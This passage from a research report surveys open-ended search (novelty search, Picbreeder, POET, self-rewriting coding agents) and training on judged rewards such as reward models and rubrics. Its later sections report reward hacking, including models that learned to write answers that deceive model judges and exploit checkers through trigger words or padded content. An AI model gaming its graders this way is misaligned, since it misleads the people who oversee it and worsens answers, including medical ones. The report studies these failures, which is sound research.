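5. It breeds the next generation from the highest scorers, and stops when a candidate happens to reach the goal.

Lehman and Stanley tested this on a simulated robot that had to drive through a maze within a fixed time. A small neural network steered it, using six sensors for the distance to walls and four for the direction of the exit. The networks evolved through NEAT, an algorithm that starts with tiny networks and occasionally adds neurons and connections.

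One version based fitness on the straight-line distance from the robot's stopping point to the exit. Novelty search used the stopping point as the behaviour, and the distance between two behaviours was the squared distance between their stopping points. If k was 10 and ten earlier robots had stopped in the same corner, an eleventh that stopped there scored 0, while one that stopped 5 units away scored at most 25. A third version chose parents at random.

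| Method | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved | Hard maze with two outer walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Random parents | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | Not tested |

In the medium maze, novelty search took about 18,000 evaluations on average, while rewarding closeness to the exit took about 56,000. In the hard maze, dead ends lead towards the exit, and a robot has to move away from the exit to get past them. Rewarding closeness there did no better than choosing parents at random. (A later passage in the paper gives four successes, not three, for closeness in this maze.) Under novelty search, robots that stopped in a dead end where many others had ended up received almost no reward, so the population moved elsewhere.

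The unwalled maze shows that this success depended on the walls enclosing the maze. They limited the places where a robot could stop, and the exit was one of those places, so a search that kept finding new places would eventually find it. Once robots could leave the maze, they could keep stopping in new places outside without learning anything about corridors.

The comparison also depends on the fitness function. Measuring distance along the corridors would have guided the search correctly from every point, like the ideal potential in reward shaping. But a designer must know the route to calculate that distance, and nobody knows the route to an ambitious goal. Novelty search again did better in a harder test with a simulated two-legged robot, producing walkers that went significantly farther than those evolved with an objective.

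### Breeding pictures without a plan

Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 to about 2016, let people do a similar search by eye. A visitor saw 15 images and chose the ones they liked, and the site bred a new set from them. A small neural network drew each image by turning the coordinates of every point into a brightness, and NEAT altered the networks. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) explain in *Picbreeder* that one person usually tires after 10 to 20 generations, but the site's users could publish an image and anyone else could continue from it.

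By 2011 users had published over 7,000 images. Stanley later counted almost 10,000 images and more than 1,000 users in *The Picbreeder Experiment*. Most possible networks draw shapeless blobs, yet users found butterflies, cars and a skull. The skull took 74 generations, and its ancestors look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Secretan and colleagues admit that most visitors showed little interest in breeding images and that the results did not match the work of expert designers.

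Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, turned six Picbreeder images into targets. They ran the same algorithm with the same kind of network, but replaced the human choices with a score for resemblance to the target. The algorithm reproduced the simpler images only with much larger networks than Picbreeder's, and failed to reproduce the more complex ones. Since it had already produced all six images when people made the choices, the switch from human choice to a target must account for the failure.

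### One skull, two networks

Some methods can succeed with an exact target. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, to train a network that draws the Picbreeder skull almost perfectly. However, they had a finished skull to copy and a layout derived from Picbreeder's network. Gradient descent failed when they used that network's original, irregular layout.

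The two networks produce the same picture in very different ways. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single connection can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the two halves become symmetrical only in the final layer, and changing any connection distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast in two other images. They call the trained networks fractured, because each network stores one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because parts that should be independent affect each other.

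This could affect how fast a system improves. A network that represents symmetry once can widen both eyes with one change, whereas a fractured one has to learn the change twice. If large models are fractured, training on exact objectives may produce high scores while making each new skill harder to add. Kumar and colleagues give a suggestive example in which the language model GPT-3 could add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but not 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 could do both, but it may have learned either a single method of adding or separate methods that cover more cases.

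Results from one small image domain can show that two networks with identical performance may be organised differently. They can't show that the target caused the difference, because the networks also differ in how they grew, which algorithm altered them, and whether people who like symmetry chose their ancestors. Woolley and Stanley's experiment provides some evidence that the target was responsible, since its networks became bloated even though the algorithm stayed the same. But learning symmetry as a general rule is much less useful for drawing one skull than for modelling thousands of symmetrical examples, and Kumar and colleagues accept that more data might unify a model's fractured pieces.

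### Vision-language models in place of people

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a rebuilt version of Picbreeder in which vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, replace the users. Each run had 2,000 sessions. In each session the model, usually Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose a starting point, selected parents for 20 generations and published one image. The model's instructions described how the site works but set no goal.

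On its own, the model produced an archive hardly more varied than random choices did. On a measure of visual variety, random choices scored 0.612, the model 0.614 and human users 0.681. The model's archives contained dozens of near-copies of a few forms, such as foxes and fishbones. Replacing a quarter of its selections with random ones raised its score to 0.638, and prompting it with short descriptions of 1,000 different personalities raised it to 0.665. When a model captioned the images selected using these personalities, the captions were slightly more varied than those for the human archive (0.734 against 0.730).

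The numbers overstate how well the models did. Between 10% and 20% of the images in the archives with many personalities were busy, unreadable patterns. Earle and colleagues suspect that these patterns confused the models that judged them. Despite the numbers, they found the human archive more evocative and diverse. People also took larger leaps. One lineage went from a face to an eye, then a frog, then a car.

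More memory did not reliably help. When the model could see its last ten steps, it filled several archives with almost photographic images of soda cans. Most likely, Picbreeder relied on many people with conflicting tastes, and one judge with stable favourites is a poor substitute. Current models may do better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which dates from 2025, although the newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse in the same test.

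### Archives, and problems that evolve

Picbreeder kept every published image available as a starting point. Quality-diversity algorithms automate this. In the best-known form, designers divide possible behaviours into cells, for example by how much a walking robot uses each leg, and an archive keeps the best candidate found in each cell. The program repeatedly copies an archived candidate, alters it, and stores the result if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the candidate already there. A hopping robot stays in the archive until a better hopper replaces it, even if every walker is faster. These algorithms therefore use an exact score, but only to compare similar candidates.

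POET, which Uber researchers introduced in 2019, evolves the problems as well. As Hughes, Dennis and colleagues describe in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), it pairs each agent with a terrain, then makes small changes to the terrains and looks for challenging ones on which the agents' results diverge. It sometimes moves agents to other terrains, where a skill learned for one obstacle may help with another. Agents eventually solve terrains that they could not learn to solve by training on them directly. POET illustrates the stepping-stone argument because it has no final terrain to aim for, although it scores agents exactly on every terrain.

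### What makes a process open-ended

Hughes and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, define open-endedness relative to an observer who watches a system produce a sequence of things, such as designs or strategies, and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The system is novel if, for every t and every T > t, there is a later item T′ with

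E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)],

so that an observer who stops learning will always meet something harder to predict. It is learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)],

so that seeing more of the past always helps. An open-ended system is both. The noisy television that traps curious agents is not. If it shows pure static, it stops being novel once the observer has learned the distribution of the noise, and if it keeps jumping to unrelated channels, it isn't learnable.

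A sequence of aircraft designs might be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which couldn't learn from it, or for an alien who already knows more about flight. Whether a system seems open-ended also depends on how long the observer watches. AdA, a DeepMind agent trained on a space of 25 billion simulated tasks, kept acquiring surprising skills for about a month before the novelty levelled off.

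Hughes and colleagues claim that any artificial superhuman intelligence, meaning a system that outperforms every human at a wide range of tasks, must be open-ended. People accumulate knowledge and technology by inventing things, testing them and building on the results, so a system that surpasses people must do the same. They argue that a fixed collection of text is unlikely to be enough, because it rarely records how discoveries came about and because producing something new requires adapting to what already exists.

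The claim depends on counting discovery as one of the tasks. A system with fixed skills could outperform everyone at existing work, such as surgery or translation, and still eventually stop surprising anyone. The conclusion that language models are not open-ended was also about models trained on fixed datasets, but reinforcement learning now lets models learn from their own attempts.

Even if the claim is right, it doesn't favour vague objectives. One of the paper's examples of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, which had an exact rule for winning but kept finding strategies that surprised experts and taught them something. Open-endedness requires a supply of new, learnable problems, and an exact objective can provide one if the opponent or the environment keeps changing.

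### Where a target comes back in

An obvious objection to Stanley and Lehman is that their searches do have targets. Novelty is an exact training objective, and someone has to decide what counts as different behaviour. In the maze experiment, Lehman and Stanley described each robot by where it stopped, and the goal was to stop at the exit. When they instead described each robot only by its distance from the exit, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. Robots far apart in the maze could then count as the same, so the search missed useful intermediate behaviours.

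The measure of novelty did not have to be finely tuned. Describing a robot by 200 points along its path, instead of by its final position, made no significant difference. Dividing the maze into just 16 squares made the search about three times slower, but it still worked. So the designers needed a rough idea of which differences matter, and that takes much less knowledge than judging how good each attempt is.

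Picbreeder's users judged every image by their own taste, so the site had plenty of feedback, but no definite rule determined their choices and they shared no target. This is a clearer exception to premise 2 than novelty search, because the guidance was loose in every sense and still led to the skull. It was also slow, since the site's first 7,000 images took more than 140,000 generations of human choices.

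Survival is looser still. Natural selection produced human brains although nobody set intelligence as a target, which makes it the standard counterexample to the idea that general ability needs a stated objective. It can be called an optimizer in a limited sense. If offspring inherit a trait z exactly, its average in the population changes in one generation by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where w is an individual's number of offspring and w̄ the average number. Suppose half of a population carries a gene, and carriers leave 1.1 offspring on average while the others leave 1. The carriers' share then rises from 50% to 52.4%. Selection favours whatever goes with more offspring now, and the equation has no term for intelligence or for any advantage that will arrive later.

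Biologists disagree about whether selection drives the growth of complexity. Stephen Jay Gould argued that life began near the minimum complexity a cell needs, so random change could spread only towards greater complexity. Others hold that strong selection can prevent innovation by removing imperfect intermediate forms. Lehman and Stanley draw on this view, which they call controversial, to argue that novelty contributes more to the growth of complexity than competition does.

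Simulated worlds with no goal except survival have so far been disappointing. In Tierra, small programs competed for space on a virtual computer, and parasites and defences against them evolved, but it was hard to get the simulation to keep producing new things. Natural selection on Earth has operated in a far richer world for more than three billion years.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

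The Darwin Gödel Machine uses an archive to improve a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the surrounding code that gives it instructions and tools. Starting from a single version, the agent edits this code while the language model stays the same. The program tests each new version on a benchmark and adds successful ones to the archive, from which it picks the parents of later versions. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that the original system's score rose from 14% to 38% on 50 training tasks from Polyglot, a programming benchmark, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark.

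In that system, a fixed procedure written by people determined what the agent should try to improve. Zhang and colleagues made this procedure part of the code that the agent can rewrite, and called the result a hyperagent. The hyperagent made similar gains on Polyglot. They also tested it on predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and on writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot.

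| Version | Predicting paper decisions | Designing robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Without the archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Without changes to the improvement procedure | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Existing human-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

These are median scores from five runs on tasks that the agents had not practised. In the robot tests, agents practised writing rewards for walking, then had to write one that made the robot's body rise as high as possible. The full system almost always found rewards that made the robot jump, while a version of the older system that people had adapted to the task often got stuck on rewards that only made it stand tall.

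The archive comparison is weaker than it looks in the table. The starting agent scored zero on papers because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format. Without the archive, results varied widely, with a 95% interval for the median of 0 to 0.56. In that version, every new agent also replaced its parent, even when the new agent was worse. The test therefore shows that being able to return to earlier agents helps. To show that variety helps, Zhang and colleagues would also have needed to test a version that always built on the best agent so far.

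The target here is again a benchmark with fixed tests. In the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents is also fixed, and it favours agents with high scores and those with few working offspring. Agents are not rewarded for being different. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a successor, does not reward difference either. It defines an agent's value as its expected success rate on coding tasks, and it uses the archive mainly to compare how one agent fails on several tasks or how several agents handle the same task. By rewriting only the code around a Qwen model, it raised the model's Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%, a large gain on an objective as exact as any in programming.

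An archive does not guarantee variety either. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model decide what kind of training text to write for itself from a passage, then tested its memory of the passage. With an archive of its best and worst earlier strategies, the model reached 45.1% accuracy, higher than without the archive but below the 50.3% from the best human-designed strategy. Its strategies soon became alike with or without the archive, and the archive could speed this up. Cheong and colleagues suggest that the search may need an explicit reward for novelty, which none of these self-modifying systems had.

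### People who learn more without a specific goal

Psychologists have found something like deception in human learners. In 1982 John Sweller and Marvin Levine found that people who knew where the goal was in mazes and other puzzles learned less about the structure of the problem. Sweller and colleagues later gave students geometry and physics problems, asking some to find one particular quantity and others to find as many as they could. The students without a specific goal were quicker to adopt the methods that experts use.

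Sweller's explanation is that a specific goal encourages means-ends analysis, in which a person keeps comparing the present state with the goal and looks for a move that reduces the difference. This can solve the problem, but it uses so much working memory that little is left for noticing general rules.

Regina Vollmeyer, Bruce Burns and Keith Holyoak tested this in 1996 with a simulated tank of sea animals. Participants could change conditions such as the water's temperature and salt content and see how the animal populations responded. Some knew from the start which populations they had to produce, while others explored first and learned the target later. Both groups reached the target about equally well, but the explorers understood the system better and did better when the target changed.

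These experiments were short and used small systems with simple rules, so they provide little evidence about gaining wide-ranging ability. The participants had a lifetime of practice at looking for rules and may have set themselves the goal of finding some. Sweller's explanation also does not transfer easily to machines, because gradient descent does not have to share a limited working memory between solving a problem and learning from it.

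A different explanation might apply to machines too. Someone pursuing one target mainly sees the part of the system on the way to it, while someone exploring gathers information that is also useful for other targets. Jin and colleagues' theorem on exploration without a reward is a precise version of this idea for machines.

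## Training on quality that can only be judged

Picbreeder's users guided a search by taste alone, but it took them years. Training a language model to write good prose or give sound advice also depends on taste, so if premise 2 is right, it cannot be fast. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, turns a similar view into a rule. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Wei, an AI researcher, lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on:

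1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The result of the check follows quality closely, with little noise.
5. It is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

Finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side 1 meets all five conditions. Proposing a healthy diet does not, because a diet of only bison and broccoli is easy to suggest but would take years to test properly. People can sometimes make checking easier by preparing something in advance, such as an answer key or unit tests.

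Wei argues that these conditions help because they let a network make many updates, each with a lot of signal. His evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But he also points out that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would be unlikely to become popular. Researchers would therefore have had few chances to notice progress on tasks that are hard to check.

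The law is a rule of thumb. It gives no scale for verifiability, so nobody can test whether ease of training is proportional to it. Ease of training also depends on the learner. In the task of 20 yes-or-no choices, checking was equally simple for every learner, but a beginner almost never succeeded.

Wei's conditions also don't require a sharply specified objective. The first is that people agree on what makes a solution good, and they can do so without a definite rule. The fifth is that solutions can be ranked by quality. A reader who can put ten drafts in order meets this condition, but, as Wei notes, an answer key that only marks each attempt right or wrong does not. So the law is compatible with fast training on some kinds of quality that can only be judged.

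### How a preference becomes a number

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which are easy to recognise but hard to define in terms of joints and angles. A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. About 900 choices, made in less than an hour, were enough. The choices carried at most 900 bits of information, but nearly all of it was about backflips.

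The robot needed far more feedback than a person could give, so the researchers trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict the person's choices. A reward model gives each attempt a score r. In the usual version, the probability that a person prefers attempt A to attempt B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises an option's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the person's actual choices as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then uses the scores as rewards. AI companies later trained chatbots in the same way, using people's preferences between answers.

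A single score doesn't show what was good or bad about an answer. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, describe how researchers turned to rubrics, which are explicit lists of criteria of the kind teachers use to mark essays. Another language model, the judge, usually decides which criteria an answer meets. If criterion k has weight w_k, and s_k is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

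R = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k.

A rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for advising an ambulance, 3 for asking when the pain began and 2 for avoiding jargon. An answer that only advised an ambulance and avoided jargon would get 7 of the 10 points, for a score of 0.7.

### Why the score can rise while quality falls

A reward model or rubric score is a proxy for the quality people want. *RubricArmor* (2026) defines reward hacking more strictly than this report has so far, as occurring when raising an imperfect proxy lowers the true objective.

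This can happen even if the proxy is a good guide at first. Suppose a judge gives a medical answer one point for each relevant fact. An untrained model leaves out important facts, so adding them improves both the score and the answer. Once the answer includes them all, the model can still earn points by adding minor or doubtful ones. These make the answer longer and less accurate, but the score keeps rising, so it can't be used to tell when the model should stop.

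Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured the effect in 2023. They used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxies on its verdicts. They then optimised answers against a proxy and recorded both scores. When they drew many answers and kept the one the proxy liked best, the gain in true score followed the curve

d (α − βd),

where d measures how far the selection had moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β depended on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true score rises until d = 5, and the whole gain is gone by d = 10, although the proxy's score is still rising. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d. Larger proxies allowed more improvement before the decline.

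Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with language models as judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained smaller judges on scores from a strong reference judge. When the small judges gave scores without reasoning first, the models trained on those scores showed the same pattern: the small judge's scores rose while the reference judge's fell.

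Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to solve the problem, since the reference judge's marks rose too. But the trained models had learned to write answers that deceived the reference judge, and these also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. Testing the small judges before training would have given little warning, because they agreed with the reference judge about equally well on ordinary answers, whether or not they reasoned first.

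A gain that only model judges have confirmed is therefore weak evidence of better writing.

### Rubric Curriculum RL

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write short fiction without human ratings or a stronger model as judge, then asked people to compare the results. The method relies on models being better at judging stories than writing them, since a model may recognise the better of two stories without being able to write one as good. To measure this gap, they had Qwen models write several stories for each prompt, compare every pair and pick a favourite. GPT-5.2, acting as an outside judge, preferred the favourites to single stories more than half the time, even when the model had only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one.

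Motwani and colleagues prove that the expected gain from choosing between two stories is a product,

gap = μν,

where μ is the average difference in quality between two of the model's stories. The other factor, ν, is the probability that the judge picks the better one, minus one half, with larger differences in quality counting for more. If quality runs from 0 to 1, two stories differ by 0.2 on average, and the judge is right 70% of the time, the gap is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. They also show that a small enough training step raises average quality in proportion to the gap. Progress stops if the stories become equally good or the judge can no longer tell them apart. If the judge starts to favour worse stories, ν is negative and training makes the model worse.

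The method has two main parts. One is a reward based on comparisons:

1. The model writes eight stories for a prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the original model compares every pair on one criterion, such as whether the plot is coherent.
3. Each story's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats, so a story that beats five earns 5/7, or about 0.71.

The average reward is always one half, so a habit that pleases the judge can't raise all eight rewards at once, whereas it could if the judge gave marks out of ten.

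The other part is a rubric that changes during training. It starts with one criterion, whether the story follows the prompt, and gains another every 100 steps until it has 13. The newest criterion has half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally.

Motwani and colleagues chose how often to switch criteria after training models on one criterion at a time for 200 steps. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined, as in Gao's curves. Switching to a new criterion at that point keeps most of the benefit and avoids much of the harm.

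Judging each criterion separately also provides more information. If 13 criteria matter equally and two stories are nearly equal in quality, then by their calculation an overall verdict carries only about 1/169 as much information about any one criterion as a verdict on that criterion alone.

With a fixed rubric and absolute scores, the trained model's win rate against the original 4-billion-parameter model levelled off at 55–65% within a few hundred steps. With the full method, the win rate was still rising after 1,000 steps and reached about 75% by step 1,300. GPT-5.2 judged those comparisons, but three professional annotators also preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time. The full method raised the small model's win rate against an 8-billion-parameter model from 12% to 40%.

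Motwani and colleagues then applied the method to HealthBench, a set of health conversations with detailed grading criteria. Its consensus subset uses only criteria that several medical professionals confirmed.

| Rubric and reward | Story win rate over original model | Gain on HealthBench | Gain on consensus subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, absolute marks | 57.5% | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Fixed, comparisons | 69.6% | Not reported | Not reported |
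| Changing, absolute marks | 55.7% | 13.4% | 23.9% |
| Changing, comparisons | 73.9% | 14.6% | 25.4% |

On health questions, the changing rubric accounts for most of the improvement. For fiction, comparisons matter more, and changing the rubric helps only alongside them. On another writing benchmark, comparisons with a fixed rubric scored slightly higher than the full method (82.0 against 80.9). Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can consistently mark a health criterion such as listing a treatment's side effects, but not the clarity of a plot.

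The order of the criteria mattered little. For stories, three random orders gave win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%, at least as high as the planned order's. Randomly leaving out some criteria while using absolute marks also raised the win rate, from 57.5% to 65.7%. So a changing objective generally did better than a fixed one, even when the changes were random.

These are large gains from a loose objective, but they come from small models, and a model can beat a 4-billion-parameter model at fiction and still be far from writing well. Training also ended 100 steps after the last criterion was added, so the experiment doesn't show whether progress would have continued without new criteria.

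### What rubrics leave out

A rubric can fail because the judge applies it badly or because it describes the wrong thing. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated these causes by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge. They used three leading models to check the judges' verdicts.

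With the weak judge, the share of newly earned medical marks that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. The judge often gave a mark when the answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements. The model's HealthBench score rose until step 200, but by step 450 it had lost a quarter of that gain. With the strong judge, the share of rejected marks stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score was still rising when training ended.

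However, a stronger judge did not make the answers better overall. The three checkers preferred the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they compared answers without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

The rubrics gave about 90% of their weight to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% to being correct or leaving something out. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than the many ways an answer can be misleading or bloated. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that they found a correlation and did not test whether different weights would solve the problem.

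*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar split in medical consultations. Training raised the coverage score by 5 points, but the appropriateness score, which the reward did not include, fell by 28 points to less than half its original level. This happened in every run and with both model sizes. Judges from two model families compared answers without a rubric and preferred those from the untrained model.

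Qualities that a rubric does include can also get worse. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, broke rubric scores into parts and found that some fell as the total rose. This can happen when the total is a weighted sum, because a model that loses two points on clarity but gains three on detail still scores higher overall. Their remedy is to compare answers with one another on each quality separately.

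Fixed rubrics can also stop distinguishing between answers. After 600 steps of one training run in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight answers earned full marks on 41.2% of prompts. GRPO gets no training signal from identical scores, so the rubric no longer helped on those prompts, even if some answers were much better than others. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having the judge write new criteria for each pair of answers, based on how the two differ.

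Other researchers try to repair the rubric or make it harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* looks for defects in the rubric before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random set of criteria at each step, so the model never trains twice on the same rubric.

Rubrics work better when some of their criteria are checked exactly. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained a model on questions about images. A program checked the criteria that had exact answers, and a judge decided the others. An answer that failed an essential criterion received no reward, even if it met all the others. Across 15 benchmarks, the average score was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than when training rewarded only the final answer.

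Judges can also give more detailed feedback than a score. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model learned to build interactive web pages, and a judge traced each fault to the code that had probably caused it. If the page scored below its group's average, training gave that code three times the usual weight. The pass rate on one benchmark was 14.4 points higher than after supervised training alone, and the score on another rose by 4.5. This counts against premise 2, since the judge gave feedback on particular parts of an attempt, whereas a verifiable reward usually gives one number for the whole.

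### How much error training tolerates

Judges make mistakes, but random mistakes may do little lasting harm. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a formula for how the share p of wrong answers changes during training with GRPO:

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)².

Here η is the learning rate, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and J, as before, is 1 minus the sum of the checker's two error rates. If J is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, and the checker's errors only slow the process. If J is zero, the model doesn't improve on average, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. A judge that makes each kind of error 30% of the time has a J of 0.4, so the model should take longer to train but end up as good as it would with a perfect judge. Experiments with Python problems confirmed that learning reverses when J falls below zero.

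Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much grading error training can tolerate on simple programming problems. They reversed all the test results in randomly chosen groups of attempts. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed within about 1 point of its normal score when up to 20% of groups were reversed, and within about 2 points at 30%. At 40%, its score dropped sharply. The uncertainty is larger than the 1- and 2-point differences, so these results don't establish 30% as a safe limit. Reversing the results of 10% of individual attempts seemed to do more harm than reversing 10% of whole groups.

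Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a judge, a model that read the code and predicted which tests it would pass. This compares an exact reward with a judged one unusually directly, because the problems were the same and real tests measured the results. The trained model's average test score was 0.487 before training and at best 0.900 after training on real tests. With a judge of 30 billion parameters it reached 0.871, or 93% of that gain, and with a judge of 4 billion it reached 0.704, or about half. Each judge was run only once, and predicting test results is a narrower task than judging prose.

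Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that many of the supposedly wrong training answers in earlier studies were correct. When they trained a model on answers that really were wrong, it did 8–10% worse on mathematics than one trained on correct answers. On database queries, real mistakes by human annotators reduced accuracy by 5–12%.

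Gupta and Joshi explain the difference between the two sets of results by the kind of error involved. Random errors largely cancel, but Zhu and Kang took their wrong answers from the model's own mistakes, so the errors pushed training in a consistent direction. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are worse still. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) built such errors into a checker for arithmetic problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, when the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When it wrongly accepted answers that began with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The difference depended on how often the model already used the word and how much it gained from using it.

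Model judges often make systematic errors. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a judge gave credit for phrases that usually introduce reasoning, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted only of "Thought Process:". In another, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, though that accuracy would have been ample if their errors were random. Judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Adding judges has limited benefit because they make similar mistakes, and nine leading models together were only about as useful as two independent votes.

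### Slower gains or a lower ceiling

The kind of error a judge makes determines whether judged rewards slow training or limit how far it can go. If reasonable readers disagree at random, training needs more comparisons but can still reach the same level. With a limited budget, it may stop short of that level, so slower learning can look like a lower limit. If judges share a bias, more comparisons teach the model to exploit it sooner. The plateaus under fixed rubrics and the declines in answer quality come mostly from shared bias.

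Mahmoud and colleagues raised the ceiling by using a stronger judge, and Motwani and colleagues raised it by comparing answers and changing the criteria. No study here measures judged and exact rewards on a common scale across open-ended work, so we don't know how much judged rewards slow capability gain, if at all. The programming experiment suggests that the slowdown can be small if the judge is good.

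A rubric can make parts of a vague objective sharp. It is a factual matter whether an answer gives a dose in milligrams, while whether a story has emotional depth still depends on the judge. But even a rubric made up entirely of exact criteria would replace "give sound advice" with "meet these criteria". In the medical experiment, a stronger judge reduced false credit because it applied the criteria more accurately, but the answers were still worse than the untrained model's because the model was still trained on the replacement objective. The substitution does less harm when the criteria cover most of what matters and training stops, or the criteria change, before the model starts to exploit what they leave out.

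Premise 2 is false as worded, because comparisons by people or models can supply rich feedback without a definite rule for quality. The evidence better supports a weaker version, that a judged objective stops being a good guide earlier in training than an exact one does. The pace of improvement then depends partly on how quickly people or models can notice what the current criteria miss and write better ones.

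## Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over

The limits of judged rewards would matter less if practice at checkable tasks also improved work that nobody can check. A model trained on mathematics and code might then get better at legal argument or at choosing research projects, and exact objectives in a few fields could drive rapid gain in every field. According to Premise 3, ability does not spread this far.

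### One reward in a rich world

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) reject premise 3 in its most general form. They propose that every ability associated with intelligence, including language and social skill, can arise from an agent maximising a single reward, provided its environment is rich enough. Their example is an agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, invent quarrying machines and build a company. They argue that many other rewards would lead to similar abilities, because achieving almost any goal in the world requires them.

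"Reward Is Enough" uses Go as its main real example. Researchers used to study openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, each with its own objective, and found the results hard to combine. AlphaZero was trained only to win and learned all three together.

If the hypothesis is right, an exact and very narrow objective can still produce general ability. The breadth comes from the environment, as it did in hide-and-seek, where agents learned to use ramps because the arena contained them. But the hypothesis implies little about speed, and Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles can get some at once by walking along a beach, but may get none for years if it starts a quarrying company. For a beginner, this reward is deceptive in Lehman and Stanley's sense, and the agent would probably stay on the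 beach.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues object in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that intelligent agents have to balance several aims, which a single number represents badly. Suppose a delivery robot can be reckless, scoring 10 for speed and 0 for safety, or timid, scoring 0 and 10, or sensible, scoring 4 and 4. If the reward is a weighted sum, with weight w on speed and 1 − w on safety, these behaviours earn 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Either reckless or timid behaviour always earns at least 5, so no choice of w favours sensible behaviour. A reward equal to the lower of the two scores would favour it, so this problem affects weighted sums but not every single-number reward. However, no single number can represent some preferences, such as a rule that even the smallest gain in safety outweighs any gain in speed.

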